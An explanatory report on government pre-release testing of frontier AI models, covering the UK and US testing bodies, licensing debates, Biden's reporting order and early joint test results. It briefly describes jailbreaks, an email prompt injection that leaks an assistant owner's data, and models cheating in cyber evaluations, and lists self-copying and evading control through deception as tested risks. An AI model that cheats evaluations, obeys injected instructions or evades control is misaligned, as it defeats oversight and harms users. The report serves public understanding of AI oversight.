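# Government testing of frontier AI models before release: the objection that it is state intervention in technology development

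## What it means for a government to test an AI model before release

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model's abilities and safeguards before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Companies do most of this testing themselves, but since 2023 two government bodies, one in London and one in Washington, have also tested some models with the developers' agreement. Supporters value the early warning a government gets if, for example, a model can break into computer networks. Critics see the state intervening in the development of a technology, where it could delay products, influence their design or decide which of them the public may have.

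The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The models in this group change every few months. Their generality matters as much as their capability, because a customer can ask the same model to draft a contract, debug a program or explain how a virus infects a cell. Developers don't know in advance everything a model can do, so they have to measure its abilities after training it on a vast quantity of data.

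### What happens in a test

A government test begins when the company gives officials access to the unreleased model. Commercial models have safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make them refuse dangerous requests. Developers frequently give testers versions with those safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American testers. Testers use these versions because a model's refusal to write attack code doesn't show whether it could write it, and a criminal who got past the safeguards could exploit any such ability.

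Next the testers measure dangerous abilities, above all in cyberattack and in biological and chemical weapons. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024), published by the British testers, describes four methods. Sets of questions give a broad but shallow measure of ability; on one set of 101 microbiology questions, models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts probe the model further in areas where the question sets suggested a risk. An uplift study measures how much the model adds to what a bad actor could already do with existing tools such as web search, since a model that only repeats a textbook adds little danger. In an agent evaluation, the testers give the model tools such as a web browser and let it pursue a goal over many steps. For cyberattack, the goal can be to break into a simulated network. In spring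 2026 the AI Security Institute, as the British body is now called, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations.

Testers also try to break the model's safeguards. In early work with the company Faculty AI, the British team found that users could do this immediately with basic prompting, while more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. Newer models are still vulnerable. In February 2026 the team published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many kinds of request, against the best-defended systems.

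None of these measurements is fully reliable. When the British testers raised the cap on the computing power an AI agent could use, its measured ability changed. In July 2026 they reported that models had cheated in all of their cyber evaluations. One of their first cyber studies relied on experts' judgement and had no baseline of people working without AI. A model that fails a task under one set of conditions and with one computing budget might succeed under others.

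Finally, the findings go back to the company, which decides what to do. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it gave feedback without any warranty of accuracy, did not aim to designate any system "safe", and took no responsibility for release decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan stated that the findings lead to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", though he gave no examples. If he is right, officials already influence what reaches the market, even though companies remain free to ignore their advice.

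*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, contrasts AI testing with car safety. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and then sets national standards that manufacturers must meet. Government testers of AI run something like the crash test but have no power to set such standards.

### The two government testers

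Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, launched the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had about two dozen researchers three months later. By its own account, it was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025. AISI chooses which models to test by estimating how likely they are to have harmful abilities, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how widely the developer plans to share the model. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to a written answer by Narayan, although *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), an earlier written answer, had given the same figure six months before. AISI calls itself "a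 supplementary layer of oversight". It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand a model, fine a company or stop a release.

Its American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published agreements and assessments carry the name CAISI. Its tasks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include testing for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity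 and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements. It also has a duty unusual for a body that tests products, which is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that in May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and confirmed that the two older agreements had new terms. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies may take part. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* found that no statute backed the agreements, that CAISI could not block a release or compel a company to disclose anything, and that any of the five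 companies could leave at any time. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

Both bodies also examine models that are already public. In 2026, they jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters and run it, so testers need no agreement with the developer, and the developer does not have to share anything it has not already released.

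### Five degrees of state involvement

"Government testing" can describe anything from voluntary checks to a ban on release, and people who argue about it often have different arrangements in mind. Suppose a company plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March, and its own tests suggest that Heron can find and exploit flaws in common software without human help.

Under voluntary testing, officials examine Heron in January because the company has agreed to let them. The company can refuse without breaking a law. It can also narrow the access, end the agreement, or release Heron on 1 March against the officials' advice. It does lose some control over information, because people outside the firm now know what Heron can do. The firm also cannot fully check how they reached their conclusions, because AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Britain's arrangement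 is voluntary, and so is the framework for early access under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the White House completed that August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when officials and the company disagree about its safety.

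Under a duty to report, the company no longer decides what to tell the government or when. The law might require it to disclose that Heron exists, share the results of its own tests, and describe anything that went wrong during training. No official gets access to the model, and the 1 March date still stands.

Compulsory testing without a veto goes further, because the company must hand Heron over. It no longer controls who examines the model, and it must delay the release if the testers have not finished by 1 March. It may still release Heron after a bad result, but if it sells the model despite a written official warning, it may have to explain itself to customers, and to a court if somebody uses Heron in an attack. A law can also require testing by people other than officials. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil-society groups, notes that some jurisdictions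 already mandate evaluations, and that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have restricted deployment on the basis of third-party audits.

Under licensing, Heron stays off the market until the government approves it, so the company no longer controls the release decision. Medicines are licensed this way. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), a transcript of evidence to Parliament, Baroness Chakrabarti pointed out to Narayan that Britain has no comparable system of prior approval for AI. Narayan replied that AI is much more like the internet than a medicine, and explained that in most areas British regulators check after release whether a product complies with the law, while AISI provides an understanding of the models beforehand.

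A government can achieve much the same effect without a licensing statute. Suppose no law requires approval, but the company believes it would lose federal contracts or face an export ban if it released Heron without approval. It will wait for approval anyway. This is de facto licensing, and a company may find it harder to contest than statutory licensing because there may be no published criteria, deadline or appeal.

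An order to withdraw Heron would come after 1 March, when the model is on sale and banks and hospitals have built it into their software. The government would tell the company to switch it off, so the company would lose control of a product it had already sold, and its customers would lose the use of it. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. A government can give such an order without having tested the model, but the order only works if the company still holds the model. If the company had released Heron as an open-weight model, no order could recall the copies. The Commons committee lists safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap in British law, and the case for examining models before release is strongest when the release can't be reversed.

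### The objections

The objection that pre-release testing is a direct intervention in technology development combines at least seven claims, and a person can accept some of them without accepting the others.

- Testing a model regulates a technology and not its uses, although the same ability can serve a hospital's security team or a thief.
- It favours large firms, which can afford the specialist staff, secure facilities and waiting time that a start-up cannot.
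- It delays progress, because customers go without a finished model, and foreign rivals catch up, while officials examine it.
- It lacks legal authority, or it restricts speech by making people ask the state's permission before they publish software.
- Officials cannot do it well, since the companies know their own models better and can pay more for the people who understand them.
- It gives politicians control, because anyone who can hold up a release can also reward friends and punish critics.
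- A country without leading developers of its own would lose access to the best models, as companies would sooner skip its market than submit to its tests.

The strength of each claim depends on the arrangement. A company that lends Heron to officials by agreement, and can take it back, has little reason to complain about missing legal authority or lost months. It can still doubt the officials' skill. The AI Safety Institute, itself a tester, partly conceded this point in 2024 when it described its field as having "virtually no established standards of best practice". Poor testing does limited damage while the findings are only advice, although false reassurance could still mislead a company or a minister. If the testers can veto a release, a mistake can keep a harmless model off the market or let a dangerous one through with the government's approval.

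Political control is harder to classify because it doesn't need a statute. The Next Web observed that companies which refuse to take part in CAISI's testing invite regulation, so an agreement can be legally voluntary even if refusing has consequences. Whether Heron's developer is doing the government a favour or applying for permission depends on how serious those consequences are in practice.

On regulating uses, the British government accepts much of the objection. Narayan told Parliament that point-of-use regulation, meaning rules on what people do with AI in each sector, was right for the "vast majority" of systems, and he defended AISI's testing in the same answer. These positions are consistent if frontier models are among the exceptions or if testing remains advisory, but they would be harder to reconcile with a general licensing rule.

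Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued in December 2026 that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because a country that required it might lose access to frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). This is a prediction about how companies would behave, and it could be wrong. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Who is right depends largely on how much the companies want British customers.

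## 2023 and 2024: the proposal to license AI models and the first objections

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to regulate the AI industry. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the hearing, quotes him suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for AI models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy pressed the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any work above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Each model would have to pass set tests before release, such as whether it can copy itself onto outside computers, and independent auditors would confirm the results. He intended these rules for later systems closer to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual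 work as well as people can, and not for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

Several senators liked the idea. Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence, and argued that companies would take more care if an agency could put them out of business. But Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without scientific expertise, and reckoned that government regulation had produced five failures for every success.

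Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced an outline for legislation on 8 September 2023. Inside Privacy reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of that year. Blumenthal's office published the outline, under which an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Applicants would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

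The two senators did not specify what test results a model would need, how long the body could take to decide, or whether small developers would be exempt. They wrote mainly about licensing companies, so a developer that maintained its testing programme might never have needed permission for a particular release. That would have been a much milder intervention than Altman's proposal, which would have required every powerful model to pass a set of tests.

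### Why act before release

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) set out the argument for early intervention at length. Its authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and three of the six lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

They began with the difficulty of knowing what a model can do. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers dispute how real these jumps are. The argument doesn't depend on them, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Some models solved harder problems once users told them to reason step by step, and others improved when developers connected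 them to a calculator or a search engine.

Developers also struggle to remove a dangerous ability once the public has the model, because jailbreaks bypass its refusals. An outsider can even attack through someone else's assistant, by sending an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant pass on its owner's private data.

In 2023 a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. When Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers that February, users posted its parameters publicly online within about a week. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT, although later work found that such imitations were worse than the original. If a regulator waits for proof of harm, the model may therefore be outside any company's control by the time the regulator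 acts.

This is a good argument for examining a model early, but a weaker one for treating one successful test as proof of safety, because a model can gain abilities after release that were not considered when it was licensed. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever important new information emerged. They also thought licensing could place an excessive burden on the models of 2023, which did not yet appear to pose severe risks to public safety, and they wanted governments to begin with safety standards and reporting.

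They went further than most supporters of testing by suggesting that a developer might also need a licence to train a model, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. They pointed to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone may fly them in the US, and to dangerous germs and toxins, which most American laboratories may hold only after registering with the government. A training licence would involve the state directly in development, since officials would decide whether work on a new model could start.

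### Regulating the use or the model

Christina Montgomery, IBM's witness at the May hearing, wanted Congress to regulate how people use AI rather than the technology itself, an approach she called "precision regulation". AI used in elections, for example, would be subject to strict disclosure rules, and companies would have to assess the effects of other high-risk uses. When Graham asked whether developers should need a licence, she conceded that for some tools they potentially should.

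Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's AI lab, used electric motors to illustrate the same objection. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to a Senate forum in late 2023, he wrote that motors are used in blenders, electric cars and armed drones. He argued that it makes sense to regulate weapons and medical devices, but not motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can help to make a weapon, so he considered horsepower a poor guide to danger and the size of an AI model no better. In an August 2024 article in *Time*, he added that a motor manufacturer cannot guarantee that no customer will ever build a bomb, and that making it liable for the bomb would put it in an impossible position.

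Ng is right about many harms, and supporters of licensing acknowledge this. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of copywriting, a skill that can help a company write to its staff or help a propagandist spread lies. An examiner testing the model before release would see the same skill in both cases, and weakening it would make the model less useful to both the company and the propagandist.

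The motor comparison works less well when a model supplies most of what an attacker lacks. Someone with engineering skill still has to build a drone around a motor. If a model can find a flaw in a bank's software, write the code to exploit it and carry out the attack, its user may only have to ask. The same is true of a model that could guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon. Such abilities are dangerous whichever company deploys the model, because an ordinary subscriber may misuse it.

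Rules on uses also work only if the state can find the user. A hospital has premises and a reputation to lose, and a regulator can inspect its software before doctors rely on it, so point-of-use regulation can sometimes act before harm occurs. But a ransomware gang doesn't seek a regulator's approval before it attacks, so the police can only pursue it afterwards.

Ng's statement also complicates his own distinction between technology and applications. He defines AI technology as software that no end user can yet reach, and an application as a product that engineers build for a particular purpose. Yet he wants closer scrutiny of a company whose chatbot talks to 100 million people, although a general chatbot has no particular purpose. If a company's product is the general-purpose model itself, testing it before sale looks a lot like testing an application.

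Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Ng expected AI that finds security flaws to favour defenders, who can repair them, although he saw a risk when a hostile state attacks a small bank that has weaker tools. He reported that most biologists he consulted thought a bioweapon would still be hard to make with AI's help. He also estimated the risk that AI wipes out humanity. He put the chance of a leading system going rogue within a century below 0.1%, the chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it below 1%, and the chance that it gains the means to kill everyone below 1%. Multiplying these gives a risk below one in ten million.

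He called the numbers hypothetical, and the result is only as reliable as each guess. If a system were clever enough to go rogue, the chance that it also escaped notice might be far above 1%. More importantly, he gave no estimate for cyberattack or bioweapons, the dangers that officials mainly test for, and asked Congress to fund NIST, the Department of Energy and other agencies to estimate them. His objection therefore applies to licensing, not to officials measuring what models can do. The AI Security Institute's cyberattack simulations have since strengthened the case for early warning, though it is still unclear whether the same abilities help defenders even more.

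### Do licences protect large firms?

In June 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an essay by its co-founder Marc Andreessen that compared the campaign for AI regulation with Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they believed it did moral harm, while bootleggers stood to get rich by selling it illegally. Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and businesses that would profit from new rules as the bootleggers, and he expected the bootleggers to win. As an example, he cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks then grew larger.

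The following month he said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). He said only a firm with "fleets of lawyers" could then enter the market. He thought the lobbying was also meant to stop open-source AI, which anyone can use without paying the large developers. Ng likewise said that large companies hyped up fear to "pull up the ladder" behind them.

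Licensing can favour large firms even if nobody involved has bad motives. Much of the cost of a licence, such as the paperwork, secure computers and specialist staff, is about the same for a firm with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. A start-up also pays its staff out of investors' money while it waits for a decision. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who supported an AI agency at the May hearing, warned there that badly designed rules could keep out "the little players" and achieve nothing else. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen established firms, and suggested subsidies for smaller ones.

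There is some evidence for Andreessen's suspicion about motives. Fortune (2023) quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying it made no sense to open-source extremely powerful AI, but also that competition was at that point a more important reason than safety not to open-source models. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, supported licensing by an independent government body, according to Stars and Stripes.

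But the critics had money at stake too. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing open models. Lazzaro (2023), in *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'*, noted that many venture capitalists had already made a great deal of money from AI. Large companies also opposed some rules. When California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models, Fortune (2024) listed "a wide swath of Big Tech" among its critics, alongside start-ups, Andreessen's firm and Ng. Those companies might have liked a licence that they had helped to design, but their opposition to the bill makes it hard to see the whole campaign for regulation as their scheme.

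### What thresholds leave unsolved

At the hearing, Altman responded by proposing to exempt small developers. He told senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects should keep their freedom. He said the simplest way to draw the line was by the amount of computing power that goes into a model. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office, described a similar 2024 proposal, in which federal safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks would apply only to the largest and most advanced models.

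This answers much of the objection. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for government approval of frontier models, put the cost of training the most capable ones at over $100 million. A company that can spend that much can also afford staff to deal with a regulator, and a student or a five-person start-up would fall far below the threshold. However, the Blumenthal–Hawley outline contained no such exemption. It also covered high-risk uses, so a small firm selling facial recognition would have needed a licence.

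Computing power is a poor measure of a model's danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he warned, in a message quoted by Strange Loop Canon, that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so. A law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more models as time passes. If regulators lower the threshold to keep up, they bring in the small firms it was supposed to spare. No model trained by the time of *Certified Safe* had reached the threshold above which President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports, so the threshold burdened nobody and gave the government no information about the models then in use.

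Altman said he would prefer a threshold based on what a model can do, such as helping to create a new biological agent. Such a threshold fits the danger better, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it exceeds the threshold. A small developer would have to pay for at least some testing to prove that it was exempt from the rest.

Ng wanted the duties on a product to increase with the number of people it reaches. This makes sense for disinformation, because a falsehood does more damage when it reaches 100 million users than when it reaches 100. It is less useful against a weapon, because one user may be enough to cause the harm.

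Many start-ups build their products on open-weight models, which larger companies give away. Exempting a start-up from licensing doesn't help it if the larger company stops publishing its models because it cannot meet a licence condition such as monitoring every user. Ng made a milder version of this point about SB 1047. He said its exemptions, which he put at $10 million or $100 million depending on the kind of work, had made the bill "less bad", but he still expected its compliance costs to discourage open releases.

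### The comparison with drug approval

At the May hearing, Marcus asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to decide which medicines Americans may buy. Supporters and opponents of licensing have argued over the comparison since, and Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, raised it again in 2026.

A company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then needs the FDA's permission to test the drug on people, usually a small group at first and hundreds or thousands of patients later. If the results are good, the company applies to sell the drug for a stated condition at a stated dose. FDA staff review the evidence and may inspect the factory. The company may sell the drug only after they approve it, and it must keep reporting side effects afterwards.

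*Certified Safe* recounts how Congress built this system after disasters. In 1937 an American firm began selling a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether it was poisonous. It contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. Later an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, turned down an application for thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in other countries. The US had 17 births with such defects. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials to show that a drug is effective as well as safe.

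Thalidomide is strong evidence that approval before sale can prevent harm. But requiring approval also delays good drugs, which have to wait for the same trials and review as bad ones. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, patients protested that they would die before the FDA finished its reviews, and the agency created faster routes for urgent treatments. An agency has some reason to err on the slow side, because the public can see who was hurt by a drug approved too early but seldom learns who would have lived if another had been approved sooner.

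Frontier AI shares some of the features that make drug approval work. Developers follow much the same sequence from training to release, few companies can afford to build frontier models, and those companies know far more about their products than officials do. If officials can veto a release, developers have a strong reason to share that knowledge.

Other conditions are missing, above all a clear standard to test against. Doctors can observe whether a drug cures strep throat and at what dose it becomes harmful. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and *Certified Safe* lists writing a full set of requirements, and designing reliable experiments for each, among the major obstacles to its own plan. A model may also gain new tools and further training after approval, while a pill has the same chemistry a year later.

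An AI company can also profit from an unapproved model without releasing it, by using it for its own software and research, whereas a drug maker gains nothing by using its own unapproved drugs. *Certified Safe* therefore borrows more from aircraft certification than from drug approval, and would involve the regulator before training begins. A company would need permission to start a large training run. During the run, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. If the regulator approved the model after those experiments, it would set conditions on how the company could deploy it.

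Delay is also a bigger problem for AI. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, so a 180-day review might have been tolerable in 2023 if officials had worked alongside the company. Now that the leading models change every few months, a model could fall behind the frontier before a review of that length ended.

Medicines can also be recalled in a way that open-weight models cannot. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons of the poisonous medicine that were left, but no inspector could recover the copies of an open-weight model after its release. The comparison therefore supports examining a model before release, but without a clear standard to test against, it gives much weaker support to letting the government block the release.

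### From 2024 to the present

The licensing proposals of 2023 did not become law, and California's narrower bill, SB 1047, also failed. The state legislature passed it in late August 2024 with votes from both parties, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Kohler and Klaus, 2024).

Altman had changed his emphasis by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. If OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to shut out competitors, it gave up the proposal while competition was growing. Or licensing may have appealed to the company only while it could expect to shape the rules. Andreessen's firm has kept to its position. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025), who run the firm's AI policy and government affairs, still wanted rules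 on harmful use and none on model development.

Hawley and Blumenthal, by contrast, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, which would put the Department of Energy in charge of a compulsory testing programme for advanced AI. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), developers could not release such a system to consumers until it met the bill's safety criteria. Their 2023 outline had focused mostly on whether a company had a testing programme, whereas the bill would make release depend on the model's results in government tests. Other members of Congress made their own proposals for compulsory testing in 2026.

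## Washington, 2023 to early 2026: reporting duties repealed, voluntary testing kept

While senators were still discussing licences, President Biden imposed a milder duty by executive order. Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023, consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government what they were building and share the results of their own safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later, but his administration kept the voluntary testing that had begun in the meantime.

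### What developers had to report

The duty applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined the term as a general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if its safeguards stopped users from using the dangerous ability.

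Nobody can apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order started with a threshold of computing power. According to the Federal Register (2023), companies had to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report if their machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in about 12 days. The Commerce Department could change these numbers as the technology developed.

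A company above the threshold had to describe the training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from attack. It had to state who held the model's parameters and how it guarded them against theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests and any steps it had taken to fix any problems found. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to "influence real or virtual events", and a model's ability to copy itself.

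Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government, but officials could not use it to demand the model, and no test result barred a release. Until NIST's guidance arrived, a company that had run no tests had no results to report.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal (Federal Register, 2024), a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any large training run planned for the next six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. That is about 333 hours each if split among 15 companies, or roughly two months of one person's work.

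Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called the requirements burdensome and asked the bureau to withdraw them. The bureau's estimate may be too low, but even ten times as much work would cost little compared with training a frontier model. The foundation's other complaint, that the rule threatened companies' proprietary information, is more serious. A rival or a foreign spy would value a list of every large training run in the country. Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican who chaired a House cybersecurity panel, pointed out that hackers had broken into Commerce Department staff's emails the year before. The bureau promised to keep the reports confidential by law, which would limit what officials could disclose but would not prevent hacking.

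### A law from the Korean War

A president usually needs a statute to compel private companies to hand over information. Congress had not passed one for AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that the government could get the goods it needed for defence, if necessary by putting its own orders ahead of other customers'. Later presidents used it to speed up the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline and, during the Covid pandemic, to obtain ventilators and vaccines.

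Biden's order used Title VII, a less drastic part of the Act. Title VII lets the president demand reports and inspect records when "necessary or appropriate" to carry out the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

Republicans objected within weeks. Axios (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden inconsistent for using emergency powers on AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production. In Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), Senator Mike Rounds said there was "not a national emergency" on AI. At a House hearing in March 2024, covered by The Washington Times (2024), Mace called the order "executive overreach and quite frankly illegal" and warned that its new powers had no logical end date. Neil Chilson of the Abundance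 Institute, a think tank, said at the same hearing that the order would let the government surveil a whole industry for risks that had nothing to do with production.

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, gave the fullest version of the legal argument. Mehra, a law student at Yale, accepted that the Act's language on gathering information is broad, but she argued that the information has to serve the Act's purpose of making sure the country has the goods and services it needs for defence. Past presidents had mostly used the Act to deal with tangible shortages, whereas AI was not in short supply. She also thought the concerns in the order about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs had no clear connection to defence. If a company sued, a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear words from Congress before the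 executive claims a power of great economic or political significance.

Her point about fraud and discrimination is the weakest, because the passages she quoted come from the order's opening sections, which set policy for the whole government. Section 4.2 covered biological weapons, hacking, self-copying models and theft. Only its phrase about influencing "real or virtual events" is vague enough to cover something like political persuasion. Her point about shortages is harder to answer, although the Act allows studies of what industry can do as well as what it lacks.

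The administration answered in the proposed rule of September 2024. Makers of military aircraft, eavesdropping equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, and the Bureau of Industry and Security expected them to need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore had to know how many American companies were building such models, how reliable the models were, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It wanted the results of tests for weapons and hacking abilities because foreign adversaries might use those abilities against the United States. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), published by the bureau, its under secretary, Alan Estevez, presented the reports as part of its "long history" of surveying defence industries.

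This is a good answer to the claim that the reports had nothing to do with defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and section 4.2 mainly required information that a defence ministry would want. The answer is less convincing on how long the duty would last. A survey ends when the companies have answered it, but under the proposed rule a company would have to report for as long as it kept training large models. That looks more like supervising an industry than studying it. Trump revoked the order before any court decided the question.

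Democrats also had a practical defence. Representative Gerry Connolly told the March hearing that "this is not a serious Congress" and that the president was obliged to act because legislators were doing nothing. He may have been right about Congress, but its inaction does not give a president extra legal powers.

Mehra still thought a court would probably uphold an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also suggested that a president could require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks on defence networks. Such a requirement would involve the state more deeply in development than section 4.2 did, because Biden had not told companies how to train their models.

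### The first joint tests

Section 4.2 gave the government only the results of the companies' own tests. To run tests itself, the US institute, now CAISI, needed the companies' consent. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release, study their risks with the company, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements, which were memoranda, were not legally binding.

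The American and British institutes published their first joint test, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, four weeks after the model's release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covered biology, cyberattack, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. A second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, followed in December. Specialists from the National Security Agency and other federal bodies helped with the cyber and biology tests, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* did not cover safeguards.

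In both cases the testers compared the new model with several earlier ones:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges, share solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level, share solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving other AI models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
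| UK: software engineering tasks, share solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |

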